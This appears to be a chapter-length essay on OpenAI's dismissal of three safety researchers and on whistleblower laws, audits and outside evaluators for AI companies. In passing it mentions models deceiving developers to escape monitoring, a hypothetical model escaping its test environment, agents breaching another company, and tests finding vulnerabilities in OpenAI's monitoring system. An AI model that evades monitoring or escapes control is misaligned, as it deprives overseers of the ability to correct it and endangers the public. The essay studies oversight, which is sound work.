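About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the investigation. The company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, but they said they had been doing their jobs. In 2023 and 2024, directors and researchers had accused OpenAI's leaders of breaking their trust. This time, the leaders made that accusation against safety staff.

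### Two accounts of the same dismissals

Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation. Mikita Balesni, who tested models for behaviour their developers didn't intend, also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. According to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026), it reported an allegation that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on 8 October with a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Within hours, OpenAI responded that "a thorough investigation" had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information",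 in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

OpenAI also said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The table compares the two accounts.

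| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They mishandled sensitive information | Balesni believes they put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests |
| State of the rules | The policies were clear | Policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time" |
| Seriousness | Several violations, some of which the letter left out | They acted within their jobs and the working norms of the time |
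| Contact with METR | OpenAI did not link the dismissals to it | Korbak says OpenAI told him it was the reason |
| Raising safety concerns | OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for this | The dismissals have made colleagues afraid to do it |

### The three replies

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says the reason OpenAI gave, only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter also says that he tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood at the time, and that the investigation could not have earned METR's trust without close contact.

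This answers a complaint that Korbak talked to METR, but it may not answer one about what he told it, because a company can ask employees to work with an evaluator and still bar them from discussing some subjects. METR has its own copies of whatever he sent in writing, so OpenAI's directors could compare METR's records with the company's without relying on Korbak or his managers.

Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still read a model's written reasoning and spot signs of trouble. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept checking with his managers, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents. If so, he can hardly have been hiding the project. But executives can support a project without approving every document in it, and Balesni and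 his employer may have had different views of which details were sensitive. The board members he mentions should know how much they approved.

Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had received that access, with permission, for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them from her own. After opening a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

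Her account is the easiest to check, because the requests to IT, the opened message and her report to the executive should all have time stamps. If those records match her account, she made a slip that she had twice tried to prevent or correct, but she looks much worse if they show that she had been reading the executive's messages for weeks. By her account, no outsider was involved. But OpenAI described all three dismissals in the same words, so readers of the first news reports could easily have assumed that she had leaked documents.

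Korbak and colleagues also deny a leak, though OpenAI has not publicly accused them of one. On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make such models harder to monitor. The three say they don't know who the source was, and that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That is a fair point about motive, though people leak for many reasons. The three had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

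### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke or whether anyone suffered harm. It also has not said whether it had warned any of them before.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs to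 an outside expert and that they deny wrongdoing.

Disappearing messages are poor evidence of a leak. Many people use them out of habit, and Ilya Sutskever used disappearing email to prevent a leak of his memo about Altman. But they also prevent anyone from checking later what an employee told an outsider, so a company can reasonably ban them for work even if every message was harmless. Breaking such a ban would be a much smaller offence than giving away the design of an unreleased model, and OpenAI has not said which it thinks happened.

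Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, made a similar point, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he wrote that the type of information mattered a great deal because it would show whether such a drastic and potentially damaging step was justified. OpenAI could name the type without revealing the secret. It may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees, but those wouldn't stop it from showing its directors the full file.

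The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The committee can halt a model's release, but OpenAI's commitments to Delaware give it no say over dismissals. It could still ask to see the investigation. As far as press coverage shows, none of the three bodies has replied publicly, and no court or regulator has taken up the case.

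### Rules written while the investigation ran

OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say people were still working them out. Both could be right, because a general ban on sharing secrets can be clear even if nobody has settled which secrets an invited investigator may see. Korbak and colleagues describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, so OpenAI may well have had no detailed rules for that kind of investigation when it began.

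In an invented example, an employee sends an evaluator a log on Monday that mentions how an unreleased model works. The evaluator needs the log, and colleagues have been sending similar ones for weeks. On Thursday the company's lawyers circulate a rule that staff must remove such details before sending logs. If the company later reviews all the messages together, Monday's log will look like a violation to anyone who doesn't check the dates. A fair reviewer would judge it by what the employee could have known on Monday.

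Unclear rules are riskiest for the employees who deal with outsiders most. Suppose an employee sends an evaluator 50 messages during an investigation, each with a 2% chance that the company will later judge it a violation. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, compared with 2% for a colleague who sends one message. If the company dismisses people for a first violation, a sensible employee will turn down the job of talking to evaluators, or do it as slowly and vaguely as possible.

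A warning after the first violation would help a lot. With the same numbers, the chance of two or more violations is about 26%, and in practice it would be lower because the employee would learn from the warning what counts as a violation. OpenAI's reference to a pattern of misconduct could mean that the three had ignored warnings, or that investigators had added up incidents nobody had raised with the three at the time.

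Vague rules mostly deter people who want to obey, and do much less to stop deliberate leaks. Someone who secretly sends a model design to a competitor or journalist already knows the company forbids it, and fears only getting caught.

A strict, clear rule has a different drawback. If staff need a manager's approval for every message, managers control what the evaluator learns, which would leave the evaluator no better off than Boeing's directors were. For example, an evaluator might ask whether a day's logs are missing, and the person approving the reply might be the person responsible for losing them.

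### What OpenAI has to protect

Some of what safety staff know is very valuable to competitors. Balesni's project is an example, because companies can't easily agree to avoid designs that make models unmonitorable unless they discuss designs. A competitor might learn which approach OpenAI was trying even from a document with the details removed. Anthropic had a similar worry when METR assessed it in the autumn.

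Another reason to protect security findings is that anyone who learns of a weakness before it is fixed could try to exploit it. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. METR reported vulnerabilities in the version it examined. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the system in use, but METR had not checked this, according to EconoTimes. Publishing such findings once the weaknesses are fixed is much safer and lets outsiders judge how good the monitoring was.

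OpenAI also has reason to fear spying. In October the authorities arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. The case has no reported connection to the three researchers, but it helps explain why a security department might take an unexplained private chat seriously.

A company can protect all of these interests and still tell its staff clearly what they may disclose. OpenAI could have listed the kinds of information that METR might receive and named someone to decide doubtful cases within a day. That person should not report to the executives whose decisions METR was examining. A shared channel that records every message would protect the company against leaks and the employee against false accusations.

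The rules should also be more lenient with people who report their own mistakes. If Wang's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed someone who had owned up within minutes, which gives the next employee who opens the wrong email a strong reason to say nothing. Based on the tax-return experiments, Kim and colleagues recommended rewarding early honesty, and OpenAI could easily have done so here.

### The letter's three requests

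Korbak and colleagues did not ask for their jobs back. They asked OpenAI to:

1. keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and not use the dismissals as a reason to end or restrict that work, including METR's;
2. preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, and not go ahead with developments that reduce it for as long as safety depends on it;
3. reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

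On the second request, OpenAI said it agreed that keeping models monitorable needed a commitment from the whole industry, including itself. This is weaker than the letter's request, because a company can support an industry agreement and continue with a less monitorable design until one exists, much as Anthropic's February policy made some of the company's delays depend on what competitors did.

On the third, OpenAI praised the three researchers for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas" but did not announce any new rules for outside work. Employees can't learn from that praise whether an evaluator may see a particular log. Publishing a set of rules would have been the easiest of the letter's requests to grant and would have revealed no secrets.

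### What became of Altman's pledge

The first request refers to Altman's promise to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access. He made it on 12 September, the same day Dario Amodei made a similar promise for Anthropic, so the two promises are easy to compare.

Anthropic had given METR staff access within five weeks. On 9 October OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. By 23 October it had not given a date. The pilot programme it announced in November seems, from NPR's description, to fall well short of the pledge.

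The delay alone is weak evidence of bad faith. OpenAI was negotiating with more than one assessor, and a company that had just investigated a suspected leak had reason to be careful about confidentiality terms. The narrower access matters more, because the researchers had warned that OpenAI might respond to their dismissal by giving auditors "much more limited access and scope". A restrictive pilot is consistent with that warning, but also with OpenAI having always intended to start small. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the terms it offered evaluators before and after the dismissals.

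Even generous access for evaluators would not make up for employees being afraid to speak openly. An evaluator who can open thousands of internal documents still has to know which ones to read, and usually learns that from an employee. If employees answer only the exact question asked, the evaluator may spend weeks at the company without learning about a test that went wrong.

### Robinson's resignation

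David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). According to 凤凰网, he also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases.

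He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his argument, as quoted by TechCrunch, that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

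The argument depends on how bad the worst failure could be. Learning from mistakes works well when each mistake does little harm, such as a chatbot giving a rude answer, but badly when a single mistake could be a disaster, because nobody gets to apply the lesson. OpenAI could reply that its own tests will never reveal every problem and that releasing models gradually exposes faults while they are still small, though this reply is weaker now that its agents have breached another company.

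Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than any gap in its rules. That view deserves some weight because Robinson had drafted those rules and seen how people applied them in 12 launches. Some online commenters replied that people find their conscience after making a fortune in AI. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's launches were careful.

TechCrunch reported no connection between Robinson's resignation and the dismissals. He mostly accused the company of carelessness, which is a competence violation, but an executive who knowingly accepts carelessness to launch sooner also rejects a principle Robinson holds. His complaint is compatible with the one in the letter. With clearer rules, employees would know what they may share with an evaluator, but those in a hurry may never get round to sharing it.

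### How much bargaining power researchers have

The dismissals came when AI researchers seemed to have more influence over their employers than ever. The Axios report *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) attributes this influence mainly to the researchers' scarcity. Companies had offered a few of the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives had to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best people.

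Researchers could point to results. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with legislators. It had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson said the pace of the company's own technological progress ultimately drove its positions. Executives were also facing a political backlash, so researchers were not solely responsible for the changes.

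This influence makes simple retaliation less plausible. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, and there is no sign that the company punished them for it. If OpenAI wanted to silence critics, it could have chosen more outspoken ones. But a company might tolerate employees criticising its politics on X and still punish them for giving an outside investigator evidence about its models. OpenAI might also have found a real violation and punished the researchers more harshly than it would have punished a product engineer. Directors could test that by checking how OpenAI had treated similar violations elsewhere in the company.

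Employees have the most bargaining power when many of them want the same thing and know what they are asking for. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave with Altman. In 2026, Wang urged employees to "take a stand", but the coverage describes no comparable revolt. One likely reason is that nobody outside the investigation knew what the three researchers had done, so a colleague who threatened to resign on their behalf might have been defending people who really had leaked a model design.

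Scarce skills also protect a researcher's income better than they protect oversight. A sought-after researcher whom OpenAI dismisses can probably find another well-paid job within weeks, but the evaluator who relied on that researcher loses a contact who knew where the important records were. The new contact has just seen the dismissal and may be less willing to help.

### Trust in both directions

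| Question | OpenAI's leaders in the researchers | The researchers in OpenAI's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Who lost trust in whom? | The head of safety and other leaders in Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Korbak, Balesni and Wang in the leaders who dismissed them |
| What violation did they allege? | Integrity: breaking clear rules and disclosing only part of what they had done | Integrity: dismissing people for safety work and giving other reasons. By implication, benevolence: putting the company before everyone's safety |
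| What response followed? | The researchers denied misconduct and explained their actions in the letter | OpenAI denied retaliation and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors |
| What does later conduct show? | No recovery: OpenAI stood by the dismissals | No recovery: the researchers no longer depend on the company |

Neither side offered the other much that could have repaired trust. The dismissals were a substantive response to the alleged breach, but their purpose was to end OpenAI's dependence on the three researchers. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". This is especially true of safety work, because safety staff see the company's most sensitive results. Employees also have to trust their managers to tell them the rules before enforcing them.

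The researchers sent the letter to OpenAI's overseers and asked them to share it with staff, so they still had some trust in the overseers, or at least hoped they would act. They also published the letter, so they weren't relying on the committee alone.

The trust of the employees who stayed matters most for oversight, but there is little evidence about it beyond the researchers' own warnings. OpenAI could count how often staff contact outside evaluators, but a drop could mean fewer leaks, more fear or both. Evaluators who worked with OpenAI before October and still do would be better sources, because they can tell the committee whether employees now take longer to answer or have stopped mentioning problems unprompted.

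## Laws and company rules on who must be told about risks

An employee who finds that an AI model is dangerous may want to warn a manager, a director, a public official or a journalist, but confidentiality rules usually forbid some of these conversations. Whistleblower laws override those rules for certain subjects and certain recipients. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is one of the most detailed of these laws for AI. It protects some warnings to managers and officials, but not conversations with outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak says he lost his job at OpenAI over such conversations.

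### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were the only companies publicly known in late January 2026 to have passed the computing threshold. Of the two, only OpenAI had also passed the revenue threshold. AI companies often keep their training figures secret, so the law may also have applied to Anthropic or Google without outsiders, and perhaps their own employees, knowing.

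The strongest protection is for "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to a few members of the safety team. That narrower reading would exclude a researcher who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic.

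California's AI law does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

One of the two kinds of problem that covered employees can report is a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

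The second is a breach of SB 53's other rules. A company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A large company must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Employees who aren't covered can report these breaches too, under California's general whistleblower law, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024). LawAI notes that this lets staff correct a company's false safety claims for the first time, though only by reporting them to the authorities.

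Many serious concerns fit neither category. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Child-safety concerns don't normally involve weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control, so California law would probably protect an employee who raised them only if the employee reasonably believed the company was breaking a law.

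### An anonymous channel to the directors

A large company must let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must send the employee who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

At Boeing, managers decided what the directors heard about safety. SB 53 limits that choice, but only for reports made through its reporting channel. If an engineer raises the same concern directly with a manager, nothing in SB 53 requires the manager to pass it on. A report that arrives just after a quarterly briefing could take almost three months to reach the directors, and the company might release the model in the meantime.

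If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person, but the law doesn't forbid it from doing so. The law also doesn't specify who runs the reporting channel. LawAI warns that staff may hesitate to use one run by the company's lawyers or by an executive they might want to accuse. It also points out that the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous employee. Identifying one would often be easy, because only a few people may know about a particular test result.

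Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they also have "reasonable cause" for that belief. An employee who is honestly but unreasonably mistaken could therefore follow the procedure, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the law if the company punishes them.

California will soon publish some evidence on whether staff use these protections. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary of the employee reports his office has reviewed. As with error reports in hospitals, a low number could mean that employees are afraid to report problems rather than that there are few problems. The summary would also leave out concerns that employees raised only inside the company.

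### One concern and five listeners

Suppose a covered engineer at a large AI company in California discovers that an unreleased model can escape its test environment. She reasonably believes it could then attack other companies' computers and cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company hasn't broken any law. The table shows what SB 53 does for her, depending on whom she tells.

| Listener | Protected? | Main uncertainty |
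|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | Whether a court would agree that her belief was reasonable |
| A director | Probably through the anonymous channel, less clearly if she writes directly | Whether a director is "a person with authority over" her |
| California's attorney general | Yes | How much the office could do if no law has been broken |
| An outside evaluator | No | None in the text |
| A journalist | No | None in the text |

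She could also safely tell a colleague who is a covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A teammate without that authority wouldn't count, and a company lawyer might not either.

The board as a whole oversees the company, so the engineer could argue that it has authority over her. The argument is weaker for a single director, and weaker still for Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee but isn't on the company's board.

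Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that the law doesn't specify which attorney general employees can report to. It almost certainly means California's, because it requires the attorney general to report to the state's legislature. Reports to the federal attorney general would be covered anyway, as reports to a "federal authority". But an engineer might not be protected if she went to Delaware's attorney general, who obtained safety commitments from OpenAI when the company restructured.

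Luskin also finds it unclear whether Congress counts as a federal authority under SB 53, so an employee who took a warning to a member of Congress couldn't be sure that the law applied. That matters more, because members have taken an interest in these disputes. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight exists.

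LawAI criticises the law for not guaranteeing confidentiality to people who go to the authorities. The attorney general's telephone hotline, which SB 53 lets covered employees use, offers partial protection. Labor Code section 1102.7 requires officials to keep a caller's identity and information confidential during their initial review.

SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer if she asks METR, which could quickly judge whether she was right about the model. It does cover reports to the attorney general, who may lack the expertise to judge this and, according to LawAI, has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law. The law could also have protected disclosures to evaluators who had already agreed to keep technical details secret.

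The engineer is in a better position if the company has publicly claimed that its models can't escape. If she has good reason to think the claim was materially misleading, she can report a breach of the law to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services. Colleagues who aren't covered employees can do the same.

### What happens if the company retaliates

An employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This is a good rule for cases where the company has a plausible complaint about someone who also raised a safety concern. It wouldn't protect an employee who had leaked a model design if the company could prove that it would have dismissed anyone for that.

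A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees out of speaking up. This makes the law more useful for oversight, because firing one employee can silence others.

Lawyers disagree about whether a whistleblower who sues under California's SB 53 could win damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to court orders and lawyers' fees, while LawAI expects damages to be available too. SB 53 provides only for court orders and lawyers' fees, but it leaves other remedies under state law available.

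The state can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliating against an employee who reported that it broke its own safety framework. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. The maximum fine for breaking the framework is $1 million, 100 times as much.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. It was still in a Senate committee in early June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only a committee had passed the Senate's version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the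 House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). AI employees will have no federal whistleblower law of their own until Congress enacts one of these proposals.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) give the best analysis of the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They support the bill and are campaigning for a stronger version, but they describe its weaknesses in detail. The table compares the bill with California's rules.

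| | California | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Covered employees for dangers, all employees for breaches of law | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| Dangers they can report | Catastrophic risks above a set threshold | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, safety or national security |
| Breaches they can report | Any violation of law | Violations of federal law related to AI |
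| Outside listeners | Attorney general and federal authorities; any government agency for breaches of law | Attorney general, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Relief | Court orders and lawyers' fees, possibly damages | Reinstatement, double back pay and other compensation |

The federal bill would help the engineer more than SB 53 does. She wouldn't have to be a covered employee or estimate whether the damage would exceed $1 billion, and she would be protected if she went to Congress. The company also couldn't enforce a non-disclosure agreement against her over a protected report. That rule would have helped former OpenAI staff in 2024.

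The bill protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and that wording could weaken it a lot. The engineer might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. Her employer could point to any response, such as a new line on a testing checklist, and argue that she had no protection. Gitau and colleagues found no precedent for this wording in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to remove it.

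They also want the bill to mention shares explicitly. Suppose a researcher who earns $400,000 in salary and $1.6 million in shares each year is dismissed and spends a year out of work. Double back pay would be $4 million if it included shares, but $800,000 if it covered only salary, which is less than half of what the researcher lost. Other compensation might make up the difference, but the researcher wouldn't know that when deciding whether to speak.

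Small differences in definitions have undermined whistleblower laws before. Gitau and colleagues cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under that law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress had to change the law in 2010.

The federal bill wouldn't protect employees who report breaches of state laws, such as SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft, contains its own whistleblower protections, and would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Employees could then lose some of the state rules whose violations they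 can now report, so the draft would help them only if its replacement rules were at least as strong.

### New York and Europe

New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and lets people report a danger to public health or safety even when no law has been broken. LawAI notes that the law applies to significant harm to even one person. An engineer in a New York office could therefore have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco who raises the same concern.

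The European Union's whistleblower directive also protects relatives of the person who reports. Similar protection would be useful around San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI and an employer could retaliate against one for the other's report.

AI companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must make someone responsible for checking whether the company manages its most serious risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Unlike reports made through SB 53's channel, these reports don't depend on an employee being worried enough to come forward.

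### What companies promise in writing

SB 53 requires a large company to follow its own published safety framework, so an employee can report a broken promise to the state as a breach of law. This works only if the promise is definite. Skipping a nine-day test that the framework requires before every release is clearly a violation, but the employee has nothing to report if the framework says only that the company "may consider" a test.

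Stelling and colleagues found a lot of vague wording in the twelve frameworks they assessed in December 2025. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every point would have scored 54%.

The gap was widest for governance, where the median score was 20% and the best practices combined would have scored 75%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and only G42, Cohere and Microsoft, with 25% each, mentioned anything similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, and only three earned any credit for a board-level risk committee.

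SB 53 could make companies' safety frameworks vaguer, since a company can avoid fines by promising less. The law partly counters this by listing the subjects a framework must address and requiring the company to publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had found that companies sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification. The published reasons may still be poor, but employees and directors will have something specific to challenge.

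Companies' published promises about raising concerns also vary. Anthropic lets staff choose who receives an anonymous report, which SB 53 doesn't require, while OpenAI has a hotline but did not promise non-retaliation in its framework. SB 53's monthly updates would help staff at both companies, because an employee who hears nothing for months can't tell whether the company is investigating their report or ignoring it.

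### Auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report directly to its board. Public companies and banks routinely have them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how AI companies could do the same, and compare three kinds of audit:

- Model audits test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. They give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive, can delay releases and go out of date quickly.
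- System audits check things like access controls, monitoring and incident response. They cost less, and their results last longer.
- Governance audits check who makes decisions, how warnings reach senior people and who can override a safeguard. These are the cheapest and cause the least delay.

A governance audit would help most with softened reports. An auditor could pick ten worrying test results and trace each one from the safety team's records to the slides the directors saw. In the earlier invented example of an executive who softens bad news, the penalty had to be more than 150 because directors could prove the softening only one time in ten. If auditors raised that to one in two, a penalty of just over 30 would be enough.

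It is hard to decide how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that companies released major models about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases in a row. More frequent audits take more of the safety team's time. A sensible compromise would be to audit governance once a year and have auditors do a short check before each major release.

Independence is harder to arrange because the company employs the auditors. Outsourcing the work would give more outsiders access to secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists and give them only the access they need. They also cite concerns about preserving independence in fast-moving companies led by their founders. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive sits on the board, so auditors should report to a committee of directors who don't work for the company.

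### Evaluators required by law

Anthropic has voluntarily given METR the employee-like access that Dario Amodei called for in September 2026. A law could require every leading AI company to give such access.

Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows the danger of self-policing. Too little is public about the dismissals to prove they were retaliation.

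OpenAI asked Congress that September to require independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). One of OpenAI's top executives also endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The House draft includes audits by independent organisations.

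Senate negotiators discussed going further by making companies demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws. An evaluator's warning would then reach someone who could stop a release, which SB 53 doesn't ensure.

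Security is the most serious objection to compulsory evaluators. Anyone with access to an unreleased model could leak its design or have their computer hacked. Gomez and colleagues suggest safeguards for auditors, such as time limits on access and secure rooms where people can read documents but not copy them, which would also suit evaluators. These reduce the risk without hiding the evidence from evaluators, but they make it harder for the public to check the evaluators' conclusions.

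Cost matters most for smaller companies. METR placed six people at Anthropic. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily accommodate that, but a start-up with 40 employees could not. A law could exempt small companies, as parts of SB 53 do, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. Thresholds based on computing power could also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power.

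The third objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large AI companies could support expensive requirements partly because smaller competitors can't afford them. OpenAI's support for a law is therefore weak evidence that the law is strict, though a sincerely worried company would support one too.

Evaluators can also come to favour the companies they evaluate. If a company can choose its evaluator from an approved list and switch every year, lenient evaluators will get more work. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on the industry. The regulator would need enough technical staff to recognise a weak evaluation, and it could also come under political pressure.

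A law that puts evaluators inside AI companies should also protect the evaluators' employees from retaliation by those companies. Neither SB 53 nor the current federal bill clearly does so. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators in 2025, and Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect anyone who has access to a non-public model under a written agreement. Without such a rule, an evaluator's employee who told the authorities that a company had hidden a bad test result might have no legal claim if the company had her removed from the project.
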